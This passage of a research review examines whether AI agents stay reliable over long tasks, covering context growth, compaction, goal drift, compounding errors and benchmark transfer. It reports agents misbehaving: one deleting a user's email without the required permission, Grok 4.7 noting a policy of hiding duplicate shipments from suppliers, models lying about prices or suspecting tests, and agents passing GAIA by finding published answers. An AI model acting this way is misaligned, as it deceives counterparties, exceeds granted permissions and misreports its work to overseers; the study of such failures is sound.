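The results from Li's and Song's teams are easier to reconcile if we consider rankings separately from success rates. In Li's study, the top three models kept the same order when the researchers gave them all the tools, and the rank correlation between the two conditions was 0.73. A firm that chose GPT-5 from the first set of results would still have had the best of the ten models in the second. But it would have expected a score of 60.9% and got 47.1% on the same tasks with different tools on offer. Song's predictions avoid this problem partly because all 14 models used the same scaffold, so the formula could reflect how high scores tend to be with that scaffold. A firm with different tools and invoices would need agent results from its own system to fit such a formula.

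Even Song's average error of 3.8 points is large for a firm that wants to leave an agent unattended. If the formula predicts that an agent will process 96% of 1,000 invoices correctly, and the prediction is off by 3.8 points, the agent would get either 2 or 78 wrong.

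## Whether performance holds as an agent's own history grows

Long-text tests mostly use documents that somebody else wrote. An agent that processes invoices fills most of its context window itself, with the records it looks up, the messages it sends and the mistakes it makes. By invoice 300, this history could hurt its performance in several ways. The agent may overlook the one earlier invoice, out of 299, that matters for the current one. An instruction from the start of the job, such as "ask before paying a new supplier", may lose influence as more text follows it. After several failed attempts to open a file, the agent may keep trying the same approach because its history is full of examples of it. And if the scaffold compacts the history, the summary may leave out something the agent still needs.

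### The same request with more to read

Zeng and colleagues built LOCA-bench to lengthen an agent's work while keeping its instructions the same. In one task, the agent has to find the details of final exams on a course website and in emails, then list them in a spreadsheet. The researchers can lengthen this task by adding courses, announcements and irrelevant emails. They measure each version's size by the number of tokens of tool output the agent would need to read, from 8,000 to 256,000. At each size, a model attempts 75 tasks (15 kinds, with five versions of each), and a program checks whether the resulting files and records are correct.

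The table gives the success rates of seven models from 2025 at four of the seven sizes.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
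| GLM-4.7 | 76.0% | 42.7% | 10.7% | 5.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

Claude Opus 4.5 did worse partly because its runs on the 128,000-token tasks averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice what its 200,000-token window could hold. The scaffold cut off the oldest text, and the model kept repeating tool calls to recover it. But performance can also drop long before the window is full. GPT-5.2's runs averaged 141,000 tokens in a window of 400,000, yet its success rate was little more than half what it had been on the smallest tasks. Gemini 3 Flash lost two-thirds of its success rate while using about a tenth of its window.

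Some agents failed because they stopped reading too early. Gemini's runs averaged only 101,000 tokens on tasks with 128,000 tokens to read, which suggests that it often missed part of the material, though the comparison is rough because the two counts may use different tokenizers. One agent had to list all the products in a shop that met certain conditions. It fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. Zeng's team also found agents that read a value correctly but later wrote down a different one. For example, one read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. Others forgot instructions about the format of the result.

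However, LOCA-bench doesn't isolate the effect of a long history, because an agent with more courses to search also has more chances to make a mistake. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 4% of the smallest tasks, and the largest contain 32 times as much material. If it had a 4% chance of failing on every 8,000 tokens, regardless of the length of its history, its success rate would fall to 0.96³², or about 27%. The measured rate was 14.7%, so the extra work alone could explain much of the decline. This calculation probably overstates the extra work, since some of the added material only serves to distract the agent.

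### Compaction, notes and sub-agents

Compaction is only one way to keep a history short. An agent can also write notes to a file outside its context window and reread them when needed, or give part of the job to a sub-agent, which starts with an empty history and returns only its result. Zeng's team tested these methods and several others on the 128,000-token tasks. The scaffold can delete old tool results, or show the model after each tool call how much room it has left. It can also let the model write a short program that calls the tools, so that only the program's final output enters the history. An invoice agent could use such a program to compare 300 invoices with their orders, then read only the ones that don't match.

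| Scaffold | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10.7% | 21.3% | 38.7% |
| With compaction | 13.3% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| With old tool results deleted | 12.0% | 24.0% | 40.0% |
| With notes | 8.0% | 30.7% | 44.0% |
| With a count of remaining room | 4.0% | 33.3% | 41.3% |
| With tools called from a program | 24.0% | 30.7% | 49.3% |

Compaction changed each model's result by only two tasks out of 75. It was barely tested with GPT-5.2 and Gemini, because it began at 200,000 tokens and their runs without it were usually shorter than that. For DeepSeek, compaction began at 100,000 tokens. The average run became nearly eight times as long, growing from 191,000 tokens to almost 1.5 million, but the agent completed only two more tasks.

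Notes helped Gemini and GPT-5.2 but not DeepSeek. Calling tools from a program helped all three, by seven to ten tasks each, and shortened their histories. It also raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 34% to 40%, or to 49% with Anthropic's own version of the method. With 75 tasks, a gain of four or five could easily be luck, but gains for all four models are less likely to be. The method probably works because it keeps bulky tool output away from the model. A correctly written program that fetches every page of a product list also won't stop after the first 100 products.

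Zeng and colleagues tested sub-agents only as part of Anthropic's Claude Agent scaffold, which also uses compaction. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell to 27% with this scaffold. On some tasks it launched many sub-agents without giving them the tools they needed, then had to do the work itself with less context left, and made up some details. The experiment covers only one model, which used sub-agents badly, so a model that uses them better might still benefit.

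A summary can also do harm by leaving something out. In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on a person's own accounts, deleted email belonging to a researcher at Meta. The researcher had told it to ask first, but compaction had reportedly dropped that instruction from its history. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because agents also break rules that are still in the window, as GPT-5.5 did in about 6% of Princeton's customer-service runs. A scaffold can easily prevent such losses by storing rules outside the history and sending them in full with every call. As with Replit's agent, blocking the deletion itself would be safer still.

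### Unrelated history and loops

An agent's history may contain work unrelated to its current task. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, using 56 tasks on live websites. They split each task into two parts, so that the agent needed the first part to understand the second. For example, the first might ask for hotels near an airport, and the second for restaurants "near that airport". Between the two parts, they inserted records of unrelated tasks, totalling 25,000 to 150,000 tokens.

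o4-mini completed 46% of the second parts without the unrelated tasks and 21% after 150,000 tokens of them. GPT-4.1 fell from 44% to 3%. The other two models, Claude 3.7 and Llama 4, also did much worse.

Many agents got stuck in loops. In more than 40% of their runs, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini repeated the same ineffective action until they ran out of steps, compared with 17% for Claude 3.7. The prompt included instructions not to repeat the last action and to look for another approach if stuck, but the agents seldom broke out of a loop. A scaffold could at least stop an agent after its third identical action, which would save money and let a person step in.

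Agents also tended to continue with the most recent unrelated task. One that was supposed to find a park map for Six Flags in Mexico kept looking for restaurants on Yelp. The experiment encouraged this mistake by leaving the browser on the last page of the last unrelated task, whereas agents in the runs without inserted history started on the right website. The initial drop therefore reflects both the added text and the wrong starting page. The researchers found no clear trend in the types of error as the history got longer.

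The researchers then asked the models to summarise the relevant history before each step. This modestly improved results at 150,000 tokens, but some agents wrote a correct summary and still carried on with the unrelated task. All four models date from the first half of 2025, so newer ones might do much better. A firm can easily avoid the problem by starting a new history when an agent moves to an unrelated job.

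### Running a business for a simulated year

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the company Andon Labs, tests agents over far longer histories by having them run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid $2 a day, and had to order goods by email, stock the machine and set prices. Most runs used about 25 million tokens, but the model received only the last 30,000 tokens of its history at any time and had tools for keeping notes.

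Every model had runs that collapsed, usually after a small misunderstanding. The agent would assume on the morning of the expected delivery date that its goods had already arrived, when they were due later that day. When its attempt to restock the machine failed, it would try to solve a problem that waiting would have fixed. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and tried to report a continuing $2 charge to the FBI. In another, o3-mini started writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

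Backlund and Petersson concluded that these breakdowns didn't come from a full memory. Across nine models, they found a correlation of only 0.17 between the average day a model stopped selling and the average day its 30,000-token memory filled up. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation is 0.81. But even a strong correlation wouldn't show that a full memory caused the collapse, because a model that does more each day takes fewer days both to fill its memory and to reach the limit of 2,000 messages per run.

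The timing of the collapses is better evidence for their conclusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled. The scaffold also set the 30,000-token limit, and the models' own context windows held at least 100,000 tokens, so none of these collapses required a full context window. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse, but five runs per setting with one weak model can't establish much.

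These models are now old, and newer ones seem to have largely overcome such collapses. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year, usually 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The best models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and show no sign of getting worse. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), those three models averaged $9,235, $14,428 and $10,537. The newer test also supplies better tools for notes and reminders, so better models don't account for all of the improvement.

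An agent's final balance depends on business skill as well as the ability to stay on task. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times as much as GPT-6 Astra earned. In *AutoVend* (2026), a related test in which one agent manages 20 machines, four of five agents did worse than a program with fixed rules for restocking. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and kept suspecting that failed suppliers and unhappy customers were part of a test, none of which is a sign that its history had grown too long.

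Models also still make memory errors. Andon says they "misremember prices all the time", so it calls a false price a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context window or made one up on purpose. An agent's notes can also preserve bad decisions. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. A wrong rule in an invoice agent's notes could affect every later invoice, so someone at the firm should review the notes as well as the payments.

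### Separating length from content

To find out whether length itself is the problem, researchers have to keep the history the same length and change what it contains. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, AIES 2025) did this for goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. It tested four models from 2024, so the scores are only of historical interest, but the design is still useful.

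Each agent managed a simulated investment fund, with the goal of minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It first had to pursue profit for 2 to 64 simulated quarters, then recognise that this phase was over, return to its original goal and sell its high-emission shares. The researchers compared the percentage of its budget that the agent invested in low-emission companies with the percentage invested by an agent that had no profit phase. If the first agent invested 60% and the second 80%, the drift score was 0.2. The researchers gave a separate score for failing to sell the high-emission shares.

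Three of the four models drifted more as the profit phase got longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, or about 18,000 tokens. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought. But after 64 quarters, and with news and emails urging it to pursue profit, it failed to sell many of its high-emission shares.

The researchers then replaced the profit phase with a single repeated token, keeping the history just as long. Drift was mostly much lower and hardly grew with length. In another variation, they kept the messages to the agents but replaced the agents' replies and tool results with nonsense. As the number of nonsense replies grew, the agents became more likely to continue the pattern than to do their job. Finally, they left the shares in place but erased the history before the agents returned to their original goal. Drift then stopped increasing with the length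 of the profit phase.

These results suggest that the agents drifted mainly because they copied their own past behaviour. But a repeated token is unusually easy to ignore, so the experiment doesn't show that a long stretch of realistic irrelevant text is harmless. Most of the statistical links between copying nonsense and drifting were also too weak to rule out chance, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. The next question is whether errors accumulate. That partly depends on a similar tendency called self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors when its history already contains some.

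*AgentLongBench* tests how well models can use the record of an agent's work. A program plays a guessing game, using tools to search for a hidden item and receiving feedback on each guess. Models then answer questions about the record of the game, but they don't play it themselves, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well they act. The records run from 32,000 to 4 million tokens, although the researchers tested most models only up to 1 million. Grok 4.1 still scored above 50% at 2 million tokens, while GPT-4.1 fell below 30% at 1 million.

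The game comes in two formats of similar total length. In one, the tools return short answers and the game takes hundreds of turns. In the other, they return long lists and it takes far fewer. The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy with 128,000 tokens of history and how much text it had to go through to collect the evidence for an answer.

| Format | Subject of the question | Text to go through | Accuracy |
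|---|---|---|---|
| Few turns, long tool output | Feedback on guesses | 536 tokens | 68.2% |
| Many turns, short tool output | Feedback on guesses | 2,044 tokens | 47.3% |
| Many turns, short tool output | Tool output | 3,041 tokens | 36.0% |
| Few turns, long tool output | Tool output | 11,440 tokens | 25.3% |

Dense tool output is harder to handle than many short turns only when the answer is in the tool output, though the researchers state their conclusion without this condition. When the answer was in the feedback, GPT-4.1 did better with the dense output, because it could skip the long lists and had fewer turns to go through. In all four cases, accuracy fell as the amount of text it had to search for evidence rose. The questions also differed in other ways, so the amount of text may not fully explain the drop.

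Qwen3-30B, a small open model, did better on these questions at most history lengths when it read the whole record than when it used external memory. The researchers tested four kinds of memory, each of which stores the history and retrieves the parts that seem relevant. Every clue in the game can matter, so a memory system that retrieves nine clues out of ten may miss the one that rules out a wrong answer.

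GPT-4.1's accuracy varied by 43 percentage points at the same length. GPT-5.2 lost 33 points on LOCA-bench when the material grew sixteenfold, partly because there was more work to do. These numbers are only roughly comparable because the models and tests differ, but together with the experiments on goal drift, they suggest that content is a larger part of the problem than length. The exact split can't be determined, especially for current models. Length matters mostly because a longer history usually contains more irrelevant text, more of the agent's own mistakes and more places where the evidence could be.

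The invoice firm's agent would therefore probably do better starting each invoice with a new history, the firm's rules in full and access to the ledger, even though 460 invoices would fit in GPT-6 Astra's context window. The firm would then have to decide what else to carry over. For example, if a supplier explained at invoice 12 that all its prices would rise in March, the agent would need to record this where it would find it at invoice 300.

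## Whether errors accumulate with every step

The best-known argument that errors accumulate with every step comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who made it in March 2023 at the NYU debate *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* A language model writes one token at a time, and each token has some probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. If the text never returns to that set, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. In slides for a later talk, LeCun (2024) added that this can't be fixed without a major redesign. He was still making the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

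The argument that errors accumulate with every step has become less convincing for single tokens. If one token in 1,000 ruined an answer, a model would have less than a 50% chance of writing 700 tokens, or roughly 500 words, without ruining it. Models now write correct proofs and programs many times that length, partly because there are many right ways to word an answer. The argument is harder to dismiss for an agent's steps, since step 40 may depend on a record that the agent got wrong at step 12.

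### One formula, two conclusions

If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and nobody repairs any errors, then *n* steps all succeed with probability *pⁿ*. To find the longest job an agent can complete with probability *s*, set *pⁿ* equal to *s* and take logarithms of both sides:

$$n\ln p=\ln s,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For even odds, ln 0.5 is −0.693. At 99% per step, ln 0.99 is −0.01005, which gives 69 steps. At 99.9% it is 693.

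| Success rate per step | Longest job at even odds | Longest job at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | none |
| 99% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

A pessimist can point out that even at 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake is only about 50%. If the invoice agent makes four tool calls per invoice, 300 invoices take 1,200 steps. Its chance of completing them all without a mistake is about 6 in a million at 99% accuracy per step and 30% at 99.9%.

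*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) draws an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. A model whose accuracy per step improves from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one percentage point on a short test, but it can complete a job ten times as long. Progress on short tests can therefore seem to slow down while the length of job keeps growing exponentially. When *p* is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles the length. If METR's time horizons counted steps, a doubling every 3.6 months would mean developers were halving the error rate every 3.6 months. The formula can't show how long they could continue to do so, which is what the two sides disagree about.

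It also treats a single mistake as total failure. That is reasonable for a proof, where one false step invalidates the rest. But an invoice agent with a 1% error rate would make about 12 mistakes in 1,200 steps. If each affected only one invoice, 12 mistakes would leave at least 288 of 300 invoices correct.

### When errors get repaired

Suppose the agent, a program or a clerk catches nine errors in ten and fixes them before any later step depends on them. An agent that gets 99% of steps right then leaves an error in 0.1% of them, and the longest job it has an even chance of completing correctly grows from 69 steps to 693. In general, if *e* is the error rate and *c* the share of errors caught, the formula holds with *p* = 1 − *e*(1 − *c*).

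The nine-in-ten catch rate is only an illustration. A checker can also introduce errors, and these can matter more than the ones it misses. If it makes 0.5% of the correct steps wrong, the overall error rate is about 0.6%, and the longest job shrinks from 693 steps to 116.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind LeCun's formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. Miranda proposes comparing it with a model in which a system moves between two states, on track and off track. If it leaves the track with probability *e* at each step and returns with probability *r*, its chance of being on track after *n* steps is

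$$\frac{r}{e+r}+\frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n.$$

The second term approaches zero as *n* grows, but the first doesn't. With *e* at 1% and *r* at 20%, the system has a 95% chance of being on track after 1,000 steps, and the same chance after a million. Without recovery, its chance after 1,000 steps would be 0.004%.

In this model every error can be undone, but in real jobs some errors are permanent. The chance of avoiding those still shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If one error in ten can't be undone, an agent with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a permanent one. If the invoice agent gets 1% of its payments wrong and the money leaves at once, the odds of at least one wrong payment are about even after 69 invoices, however well the agent repairs its other mistakes.

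Soon after LeCun's debate, people were arguing about whether models can recover from their errors. In the discussion under the forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, one commenter objects that a model reasoning step by step can write a wrong answer, notice the problem and correct it, so the chance of error can go down as well as up. The post also quotes a defender of LeCun, who expects errors to lead to more errors. In the defender's example, a model analysing a chess game wrongly writes that the queen has been captured. It then continues as if this were true and drifts further from sensible play, because the human texts it learned from contain few examples of recovering from such mistakes.

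### Errors that breed errors

Sinha's team tested a close version of this prediction, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the right answers are 88 and 57.

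The researchers ran seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) 100 times each and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. By the formula, that corresponds to an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per step, so first-turn accuracy was a poor guide to later turns. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when they did only one of these, but they struggled to do both while keeping a running total.

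Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The researchers counted a turn as right if the model added the correct number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an early mistake didn't automatically make every later turn count as wrong. They considered two possible causes, the growing length of the history and the mistakes in it. To separate them, they replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, in the same format, and varied how many of these were wrong.

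The models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, which is an effect of length. They did worse still as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect called self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with length but not with the errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but got worse as the researchers added mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning occurs because much of a model's training rewards the most likely continuation of a text, and a list of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

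Reasoning models didn't show the effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to succeed rather than to continue a pattern. Another is that they couldn't see their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers. They presumably recalculated the total from the words. An invoice agent can do the same only if it goes back to the original documents instead of relying on its ledger.

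For models without reasoning, the best of the other remedies was to show them only the most recent turns. This works because the latest total contains all the information required for the next step, as the position of the disks did in the Hanoi puzzle. Voting helped only slightly. When the researchers told models to recheck earlier totals, Gemma3 models that wrote out their steps did better at first but filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

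The team then gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even the largest models handled at most six words. With reasoning, the leading models of 2025 differed widely. The last column shows the success rate per word that the formula implies.

| Model | Longest list at 80% | Implied success per word |
|---|---|---|
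| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could, although the implied difference in accuracy per step is less than a fifth of a percentage point, which would have been hard to detect in a short test. However, an ordinary program would make no mistakes on this task, and the researchers say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

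They also looked for self-conditioning in published records of failed agents. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household chores resembled it, because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. This is much weaker evidence than the running total. An agent may fail repeatedly because seeing its earlier mistakes leads it to make more, or because it still faces the same obstacle, and nobody changed these agents' histories to find out which.

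### Whether the risk of failure stays constant

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's time horizons, with minutes of human work in place of steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of work, it completes a task that takes a person time *t* with probability

$$2^{-t/h},$$

where *h* is its 50% horizon. The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

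Under this model, one measured horizon is enough to predict the horizon at any success rate. The 80% horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5). The 99% horizon should be 0.0145 times the 50% horizon, or one sixty-ninth of it, because an agent with a 99% chance of success per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. METR's results for three language models test the 80% prediction. The first two results come from its original task suite and the third from the larger one.

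| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 3 h 52 min | a little over 1 hour |

The prediction was close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, but more than three times too high for Claude Opus 4.6. A revised version of METR's first paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), also reports that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter.

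Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted curves that let the failure rate change, and for every model the rate fell as tasks got longer. If the rate also fell within a single task, an agent that had got through the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second, which would be good news for firms.

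But differences between tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 100 hours on half of all tasks (the easy ones), perhaps because they use a programming language it knows well, and of one hour on the rest (the hard ones). Its failure rate never changes within a task. Its 50% horizon across all tasks is 4.9 hours. A single constant rate would then put its 80% horizon at 95 minutes, but the actual figure is 43 minutes, because failures on the hard tasks bring the average below 80% early on. Beyond a few hours, the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks, so most of its successes are on easy ones. Success then falls slowly with length, which makes the agent seem to have become more dependable.

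Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper, and METR's repeated runs show that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. The effect may also help explain the results for people, who completed about half the tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of those around 12 hours. A constant failure rate would predict 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives.) METR's testers differed in skill, so their results mix strong and weak performers as well as easy and hard tasks.

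*Within-task hazards of AI agents* uses repeated runs to separate the two explanations. Two attempts at a one-hour task expose an agent to the risks of the first hour twice, while one attempt at a two-hour task exposes it to the risks of the first hour and the second. If the risk falls as work goes on, the agent should complete the two-hour task more often than it succeeds at both one-hour attempts, and less often if the risk rises.

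The paper finds no evidence of a falling risk for any model. For the five leading models on METR's original suite, including o3 and GPT-5, the results favour a rising risk. On the newer suite, this pattern disappears for all ten leading models when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people on. Even where the pattern holds, it may only mean that tasks taking people twice as long are more than twice as hard for an agent. METR's data can't distinguish between these possibilities, because nobody has run the agents on the same task at several lengths.

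The uncertainty is greatest at the success rates that matter most to a firm. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while METR's curve, with values that roughly reproduce Claude Opus 4.6's result, implies 20 seconds. Ord reports that the other fitted curve implies a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does, and that the data don't show which is right. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

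These differences also affect forecasts. Suppose horizons at every success rate double every 3.6 months. If the error rate is constant, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon does. With METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, the delay is about 40 months.

### What a long task adds to several short ones

As with LOCA-bench, success can fall on longer tasks simply because there is more work to get wrong. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a method and reports no new experiments, gives the example of an agent that succeeds at each of four separate repairs 80% of the time. Even if nothing gets harder, the agent will complete all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If it completes all four 10% of the time, something else must explain the difference. For instance, its earlier changes may have damaged the code, or it may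 have lost track of the goal.

They propose measuring this difference directly. Researchers first start the agent at each stage with all earlier stages correctly completed, and multiply its success rates to get an expected rate for the whole task. They then let the same agent do the whole task from the beginning. The horizon residual is

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{expected success rate}}{\text{observed success rate}}\right).$$

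The residual uses *pⁿ* as a baseline for comparison instead of a forecast. For the four repairs, it is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41. A value of zero means that success on short tasks correctly predicts success on the long one, and a negative value means that the agent does better than expected, perhaps because it repairs its own mistakes.

The residual is hard to measure when success is rare. With 20 runs of each repair and 20 runs of the whole task, the paper's approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0 to 2.8 for the residual, so the agent might be doing anywhere from no worse than expected to about 16 times worse. The residual also depends on how researchers divide the task and what they tell the agent at each starting point.

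No study that Peng and colleagues reviewed carries out the full procedure, but two come fairly close. ChainSWE gives agents 304 bugs in 100 sequences, where each repair builds on the previous ones. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they had to work with their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures later in the sequences, 318 were on bugs that the same systems had fixed from correct code. Some of these failures could be due to chance, since agents don't succeed every time, but the 22-point drop is strong evidence that their earlier changes made later bugs harder to fix.

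In SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or more on separate stages of software projects and at most 38% when they had to work through the stages continuously. This comparison is less useful for explaining why they failed, because the separate scores don't account for dependencies between stages. For example, if stage 5 needs a function that the agent failed to write at stage 2, stage 5 will fail too.

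Both results differ from self-conditioning, where a wrong total in the history misleads a model only if the model relies on it, and reasoning models mostly didn't. Damaged code stays damaged until someone finds and repairs the fault, even if the agent reasons carefully or starts with a new history.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They inserted extra steps that the agent couldn't skip, or combined several tasks into one, and collected over 3,100 runs of GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. Success usually held up or declined gently over the first few extensions and then dropped sharply. The drop came early for websites and later for operating systems and databases, while success on robot tasks fell from the first extensions onward.

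A constant error rate wouldn't produce this delayed collapse. At 80% per stage, success would fall from 80% to 64%, 51% and 41%, with the largest drops at the start. The delay suggests that later stages are harder or inherit problems from earlier ones. But Wang and colleagues didn't measure the added stages separately, so those stages could have been harder regardless of any earlier problems.

They also had a language model sort the failures into seven types. Four types, covering 72.5% of the failures, arise as the agent works: misreading the environment, misunderstanding instructions, planning badly and building on earlier mistakes. Only the last is accumulation of errors, so the 72.5% doesn't show how common accumulation is. The labels are also uncertain. Two experts who labelled the same 40 failures had an agreement score of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's agreement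 score was 0.84, but it was compared with only one person's labels.

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems, and they recommend better planning and memory. Their results support the recommendation more than the conclusion about model size, because the published curves compare GPT-5-mini with Claude Sonnet 4. These models come from different companies, so comparing them can't show what happens when one developer makes a model larger.

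The effect of length also depends on the kind of work. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on 396 tasks that take people from under five minutes to over two hours. They made 23,392 runs and gave partial credit for completed parts of a task. Average scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 on the shortest to 0.44 on the longest. On document processing, which includes merging data from several files and finding contradictions between policies, they fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues note that the time a task takes a person can be a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs.

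They also report that the strongest models had the most "meltdowns", in up to 19% of runs, and attribute this to more ambitious strategies. Their detector is triggered by a sudden increase in the variety of tools an agent uses over five calls. It would flag some agents that were sensibly trying new approaches, and miss one that repeated the same failed call five times. Many of the web agents described earlier got stuck in this way. The 19% is therefore a doubtful measure of how often agents break down.

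The document result is more useful for the invoice firm, whose work is more like merging files than building software. It suggests that a longer job does not necessarily mean worse work on each part. However, an agent could score 0.71 by completing most of every task without finishing any. An agent that matched and recorded an invoice correctly but paid the wrong account would also get partial credit.

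## Whether success on tests carries over to unattended real work

Almost all the agents described so far worked on tasks that researchers had built or selected. The invoice firm, however, wants to know what share of real invoices an agent will handle correctly when nobody reviews its payments, if it handles 95% of test invoices correctly.

### Why the results may differ

Researchers building an invoice test would collect invoices whose correct outcome they already know, write instructions that cover every case, and let the agent work on a copy of the ledger that they can reset. At the firm, nobody knows the correct outcome in advance, the instructions leave gaps, and a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. Researchers also tend to leave out cases that a program can't grade, such as a disputed discount. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR itself lists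 five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, starting with automatic scoring.

Tests also contain errors, which can raise or lower scores. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software bugs, grades an agent's repair with tests that developers wrote for their own repair. OpenAI explains that such tests can be too strict, because developers write them to check one specific change, and so can reject other repairs that work. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Scores can also be too high, because an agent can pass without doing the work if it finds a published answer, as some did on GAIA.

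In real use, people choose which tasks to hand over. If the firm's manager learns that the agent mishandles foreign invoices and gives those to a clerk, the agent's success rate rises even though the agent hasn't changed. The agent could therefore do better at the firm than on a test that includes foreign invoices.

### Code that passes the tests but fails review

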